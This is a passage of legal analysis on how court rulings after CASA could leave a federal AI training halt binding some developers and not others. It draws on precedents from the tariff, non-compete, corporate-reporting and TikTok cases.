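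If the government lost to A and did not appeal, A would keep its protection while officials enforced the same halt against D. But if the Supreme Court later upheld the halt in E's case, the government could ask the California judge to lift A's injunction under Rule 60(b)(5), which lets courts change continuing orders when the law changes.

D can still copy A's arguments. If the Ninth Circuit affirmed A's victory in a published opinion, every federal trial judge in nine western states would have to follow it. If D had its headquarters in California, it could sue there and probably win an injunction quickly. *Mendoza* therefore mostly means that a large developer has to file its own lawsuit.

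D might instead start training and wait for the government to act. If officials then sought a civil penalty, D could argue that the government had already lost to A. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a defendant can use such a ruling against the federal government. Mendoza used an earlier ruling to claim citizenship, not to defend himself, but most of the Court's reasons for rejecting that use seem to apply to a defendant as well.

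D's position would be worse in a criminal case. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for helping a tax official take illegal payments, even though a jury had acquitted the official of taking some of them. D's managers would be unwise to risk prison by relying on A's victory.

### When one court upholds the halt and another cancels it

Suppose the Virginia court upholds the rule in a final judgment and the Texas court vacates it for everyone. The government can obey both judgments, because the Virginia judgment denies E relief but doesn't require anyone to enforce the halt, while the Texas judgment removes the rule. E may therefore train as long as the Texas judgment stands. If an appeals court later reversed that judgment, the halt would return. D could then challenge it for the first time, but E could not challenge it again.

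If the Texas judge protected only the association's members, both rulings would be in effect at once. Appeals courts might then disagree too, with the Fifth Circuit ruling against the halt and the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, upholding it. New plaintiffs would then win in Texas and lose in Virginia. A large developer with offices in several states could usually sue in a favorable court, but a start-up whose only office is in Virginia could not.

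Some lawyers consider such disagreements useful because, as *Mendoza* suggests, they give the justices several opinions to compare. But the Congressional Research Service quotes a federal judge in Florida who complained in 2026 that immigrants whose cases had gone to "outlier judges" stayed in detention while others went free. He blamed the loss of nationwide injunctions.

Court orders truly contradict each other only if one requires the government to do something that another forbids. On April 7, 2023, a judge in Texas suspended the federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. The same day, a judge in Washington state ordered the Food and Drug Administration to keep the drug available in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court suspended the Texas order two weeks later. An AI halt could produce a similar conflict if a state that favored the halt won an order requiring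 Commerce to enforce it, but standing rules make that unlikely.

### Company ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. The department expected it to cover about 32 million existing companies. On March 1, 2024, a federal judge in Alabama held the act unconstitutional in a case brought by the National Small Business Association and one of its members, but he blocked enforcement only against the plaintiffs. The association had more than 65,000 members, and the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against companies that had belonged to the association on the day of the ruling. It continued to enforce the act against everyone else.

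Judges in Oregon and Virginia refused to block the act for other plaintiffs that fall. A start-up formed in 2024 had 90 days to file its report unless it had joined the association in time.

The division lasted nine months, until a judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide on December 3, 2024. An appeals panel suspended his order on December 23, and a different panel restored it three days later. The Supreme Court suspended it again on January 23, 2025, but a second Texas order kept the reporting duty on hold until February. In March 2025, the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report at all. An appeals court reversed the original Alabama ruling in December 2025, but by then the ruling no longer mattered to most of the companies.

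B and C would be in the same position as the association's members. But the excluded companies only had to file a form, while D could lose an entire generation of models in nine months under an AI halt. The Treasury could also tolerate the exemption because 65,000 companies were a tiny share of the total. If A, B and C were three of the five developers able to train the largest models, Commerce would have exempted most of the industry it meant to halt.

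### The ban on non-compete clauses

In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival. It was due to take effect on September 4. Ryan, a tax services firm in Dallas, sued, and several business associations joined the case. On July 3, Judge Ada Brown suspended the rule only for the plaintiffs, and not for the associations' members, because the associations had not explained why their members should be protected. B and C could lose their protection in Texas through a similar omission.

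Later in July, a judge in Pennsylvania refused to protect a tree care company because she thought the rule was probably lawful. In August, a judge in Florida protected one property company. On August 20, Brown set the rule aside for everyone, so the tree care company no longer had to comply, despite its loss in Pennsylvania. The FTC abandoned its appeals in September 2025.

Employers never faced these differences, because Brown cancelled the rule two weeks before it took effect. This is the best outcome developers can hope for, and it depended on vacatur. Ward and Smith's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Nationwide Injunctions* warns that without that remedy, companies could face a rule that is void in one jurisdiction and enforceable in another. Some differences would follow appeals courts' boundaries, but injunctions after *CASA* mainly separate the firms that sued from those that didn't.

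### The emergency tariffs

In 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Five small businesses challenged them in *V.O.S. Selections*. On May 28, the U.S. Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, held the tariffs unlawful and blocked them for everyone. The next day, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled for two toy companies in *Learning Resources v. Trump* but protected only those companies.

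Neither ruling stopped the government from collecting the tariffs. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, suspended the first ruling while it considered the appeal, and the judge in Washington paused his own order. In August, the Federal Circuit agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but told the trade court to reconsider the breadth of the injunction in light of *CASA*. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down 6–3 on February 20, 2026. By then, importers, including those that had sued, had kept paying for almost nine months after the first ruling.

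The justices also held that only the trade court could hear these cases, so the toy companies had sued in the wrong court. An AI developer could likewise lose an injunction if a statute required a different court to hear its case.

The next dispute was over who would get refunds. On March 4, Judge Richard Eaton of the U.S. Court of International Trade ordered the government to repay the tariffs, according to Bradley's *Court of International Trade Orders Reliquidation of IEEPA Tariff Duties* (2026). His amended order the next day, in *Atmus Filtration, Inc. v. United States* (2026), made clear that it covered all importers, although the case had only one plaintiff. On March 6, he suspended the requirement to comply immediately. On March 27, he extended the order to imports whose customs bills had become final, but Greenberg Traurig's *Court of International Trade Expands IEEPA Tariff Refunds*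 (2026) notes that he did not yet require immediate compliance.

The government built a refund system and repaid most of the money, including to companies that had never sued. But it appealed the order in June. ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026) reported that the government's August brief said refunds for importers outside the case "cannot possibly be squared with *CASA*". The dispute was mainly about companies whose tariff bills had become final. The government said these companies were free to bring their own suits.

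Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, put the tariff refunds owed to more than 330,000 importers at $166 billion. The government had repaid over $115 billion by August, but thousands of importers were still waiting in November. Many were small businesses that had run into technical errors or made paperwork mistakes.

The trade court certified a nationwide class on October 8 to protect importers that had not sued. On November 10, the class's lawyers asked for automatic refunds for every member, and the government has until December 9 to respond. Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds* reports that companies defending Eaton's order argue that the trade court's nationwide jurisdiction lets it help importers outside the case. The government repeated in November that this jurisdiction does not, according to Law360's *CIT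 Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. The Federal Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December.

### The replacement tariff

President Trump's next tariff is an even closer comparison. On the day he lost in the Supreme Court, he announced a 10 percent tariff for up to 150 days under a different statute, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. On May 7, 2026, the U.S. Court of International Trade held it unlawful by two votes to one in *Oregon v. United States*, but blocked it for only three importers: a spice company, a toy company and the state of Washington, whose institutions import goods.

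The court dismissed the claims of the states that did not import anything themselves, because it considered their predicted losses too speculative. It also refused to protect other importers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs*, the judges said that a possible increase in one plaintiff's costs did not justify a universal injunction. If A argued that it needed the halt lifted for its rivals because chips would otherwise cost more, the government could cite this decision in response.

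The court gave officials five days to stop collecting the tariff from the three plaintiffs who had won. On the fifth day, the Federal Circuit temporarily suspended the judgment (Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues, *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*, 2026), so even those plaintiffs remained subject to the tariff (Cooley, *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending*, 2026). In June, the appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariff while the appeal continued (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). The tariff's 150 days ended on July 24, eleven weeks after the ruling.

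The patchwork had almost no practical effect, and a higher court ended it by making the winning plaintiffs pay the tariff again. A could lose its exemption the same way within days. A narrow injunction is easier to defend, though. The trade court had refused to suspend the injunction partly because exempting three importers could hardly harm the country, according to NFFS's *CIT Limits Injunction in Section 122 Tariff Case*. A would have more trouble with this argument, because a single training run may be exactly what the government fears.

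### How long an AI patchwork would last

Thousands of importers sued over the tariffs, but hundreds of thousands did not. An AI halt would affect far fewer firms, and the largest have lawyers who could sue within a day. Once A had won, D's board would have to explain to investors why it was staying idle to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. D might still hold back for a while to protect its federal contracts, but that would become harder to justify with each month of A's progress.

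E is the exception because it has sued and lost, so it would have to wait for an appeal or a broader ruling. A patchwork among the large developers would therefore be hardest to end when judges disagree about whether the halt is lawful.

Small developers may be unable to sue on their own. In her *CASA* dissent, Justice Jackson warned that the decision would separate people who can sue from people who cannot. Barry Appleton, a professor at New York Law School, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that a small company can hardly sue for money it does not know it is owed. A developer would know that it could not train, but a start-up with a few months of cash may run out before it gets a ruling, and it may not find a lawyer willing to take on the federal government for a small fee. A suit by a class or trade association could solve this problem, as could vacatur if the Supreme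 Court leaves it available.

Whether the halt would bind only some firms also depends on which rulings the government appeals. A nationwide injunction gives it a strong reason to appeal, but it can often accept a narrow one. The Congressional Research Service notes that, by not appealing, officials could exempt the few plaintiffs who win, keep enforcing an unlawful policy against everyone else, and prevent the Supreme Court from ever ruling on it. In *CASA*, the government's lawyer promised that the government would appeal its losses over the citizenship order, and it later did.

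This strategy would make little sense for an administration that believed in the halt, since A's model might be the most dangerous one. It would be more tempting for an administration that disliked a halt enacted by Congress, or that favored A. Under *Mendoza*, such an administration could lose to A, decline to appeal, and keep enforcing the halt against A's competitors.

### One exempt developer

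Supporters of a halt worry that exempting one developer would defeat the halt's purpose. If the aim is to prevent anyone from building a model that could cause a catastrophe, stopping four of the five large developers is not enough. The exempt developer might also be the one most eager to continue, since it has the strongest reason to sue. A more cautious developer that might have accepted the halt if everyone stopped would have to choose between falling behind and going to court itself.

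This concern is weaker if the halt has a more modest aim. If Commerce wants time to write safety standards, it can supervise one large run more closely than five. If it wants to slow the growth of computing, stopping four of five developers mostly achieves that. But supporters usually want a halt because they fear what a single model could do, and for that purpose even a small gap in coverage matters a great deal.

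Developers worry about losing months to a rival. Suppose A, protected by an injunction, starts a four-month training run on March 20. D sues later, wins its own injunction on May 20, and starts an equally long run that day. If both can keep training, D will finish two months after A. But if the Supreme Court suspends both injunctions on July 25, A will already have its model, and D's will be only half trained. The halt will then bind both, but A can sell a better product for as long as the halt lasts.

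The government can refund an importer's tariff payments with interest, but it cannot restore the two months D lost, and D generally could not recover damages for them. Speed therefore matters more in an AI case than in the tariff cases. The risk of such losses also gives the halt's supporters and A's competitors a common interest in treating all large developers alike, though they would disagree about whether all or none should be free to train.

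### Promises not to enforce

If the halt bound only some firms, the government could end the disparity by suspending it for everyone, as the Treasury did for American companies when it stopped requiring them to file the ownership reports. It could also offer permits to all five developers on the same conditions. Commerce might agree to this if three of them were already training and it saw little point in stopping the other two. Or it might persuade A to postpone its training run in exchange for a very fast appeal.

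But D would need more than an announcement. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. President Trump ordered officials not to enforce the law for 75 days, but Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores because they risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user. They restored it on February 13, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face liability.

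D's cloud provider would probably be just as cautious. A later administration could withdraw the promise and perhaps seek penalties for runs made in reliance on it. A formal change to the rule would be much safer, because D would then comply with the law as written. If Congress had imposed the halt, officials might not have the power to change it.

### A quick Supreme Court ruling

A Supreme Court ruling on whether the halt is lawful would put all developers under the same law. The Court can rule quickly, as it did in the TikTok case. The appeals court ruled on December 6, 2024. The Supreme Court heard argument on January 10, 2025, and decided the case a week later, two days before the ban took effect.

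Most cases take longer. The tariff ruling came almost nine months after the trade court's first decision, and the citizenship ruling came more than 17 months after the President signed the order. The developers should not count on a final answer before a four-month run ends.

An emergency order would come sooner, but it might still leave some developers bound and others not. If the justices suspended every injunction, the halt would bind all the developers. If they refused to suspend A's injunction, D and E would remain bound unless they won orders of their own. The refusal would help D persuade another judge to grant one.

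A rushed decision about the dangers of large models might rest on little evidence, and a mistake would apply to the whole industry. Lower courts would also have little time to develop the disagreement that the Supreme Court valued in *Mendoza*.

### One court for every challenge

Congress could send all challenges to the halt to one court, as some statutes already do. The TikTok law, for example, gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to it. With a single court, D and E would have no reason to look for a friendlier judge, and the government would not face conflicting orders.

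In *Atmus*, Eaton argued that exclusive jurisdiction also allows broader relief. The trade court has authority over the whole country, no other court can hear these claims, and he was the only judge assigned to the refund cases, so nobody could contradict him. He thought *CASA*, which interpreted a 1789 statute, did not limit a court that Congress created in 1980. He also relied on the Constitution's requirement that duties be uniform throughout the United States.

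The first part of this argument could apply to an AI halt if Congress sent challenges to it to a single court, but the last part could not, because the Constitution does not require uniform rules for training models. Appleton thought the government appeared to have the better legal argument against Eaton's order, so the order is a risky model for a new law.

The tariff cases also show that having a single court hear the cases does not guarantee consistent results. The court ordered refunds for every importer in March but protected only three importers in May. As Allen and colleagues point out, its judges are not bound by each other's earlier rulings. In 2025, one panel suggested that tariffs aimed at trade deficits belonged under Section 122, and a year later another panel held that they did not. An appeals court would be more consistent, because its panels normally have to follow the rulings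 of earlier panels.

Exclusive review works best if Congress also states that the court may set the halt aside for everyone. Otherwise, D could remain bound even after A won in the only court that hears such cases. The main disadvantage for developers is that they would have only one chance to win, because if that court upheld the halt in E's case, A would probably lose too.

Congress could keep several appeals courts available and still combine the cases. Under an existing statute, if challengers file petitions against the same agency order in different appeals courts within ten days, a judicial panel picks one court at random. In November 2021, the panel picked the Sixth Circuit for the challenges to the federal workplace vaccination rule. This process applies only to petitions filed directly in appeals courts, so it would not combine ordinary suits by A, B and E in district courts.

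### Bills in Congress

Congress could authorize universal injunctions or confirm that courts may vacate a rule for everyone, but recent bills would mostly do the opposite. The Congressional Research Service described several proposals to limit nationwide injunctions, all of which predate *CASA*, and suggested in July 2026 that the decision may have reduced demand for such legislation.

A general law that restored universal injunctions would face the Article III objection that *CASA* left open. It would also help challengers of every federal policy, so the party that controls the White House would have a reason to oppose it.

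Congress could solve the problem more easily in the law that creates the halt. It could name one appeals court, set a short deadline for a decision, and direct that court to uphold the halt or set it aside for all developers. It could also postpone the penalties until the court had ruled, although supporters of the halt would probably refuse because developers could train in the meantime. Or it could apply the halt to everyone until the decision and bar temporary orders exempting individual firms. That would treat all firms alike, but it would keep every developer under a halt that might turn out to be unlawful.
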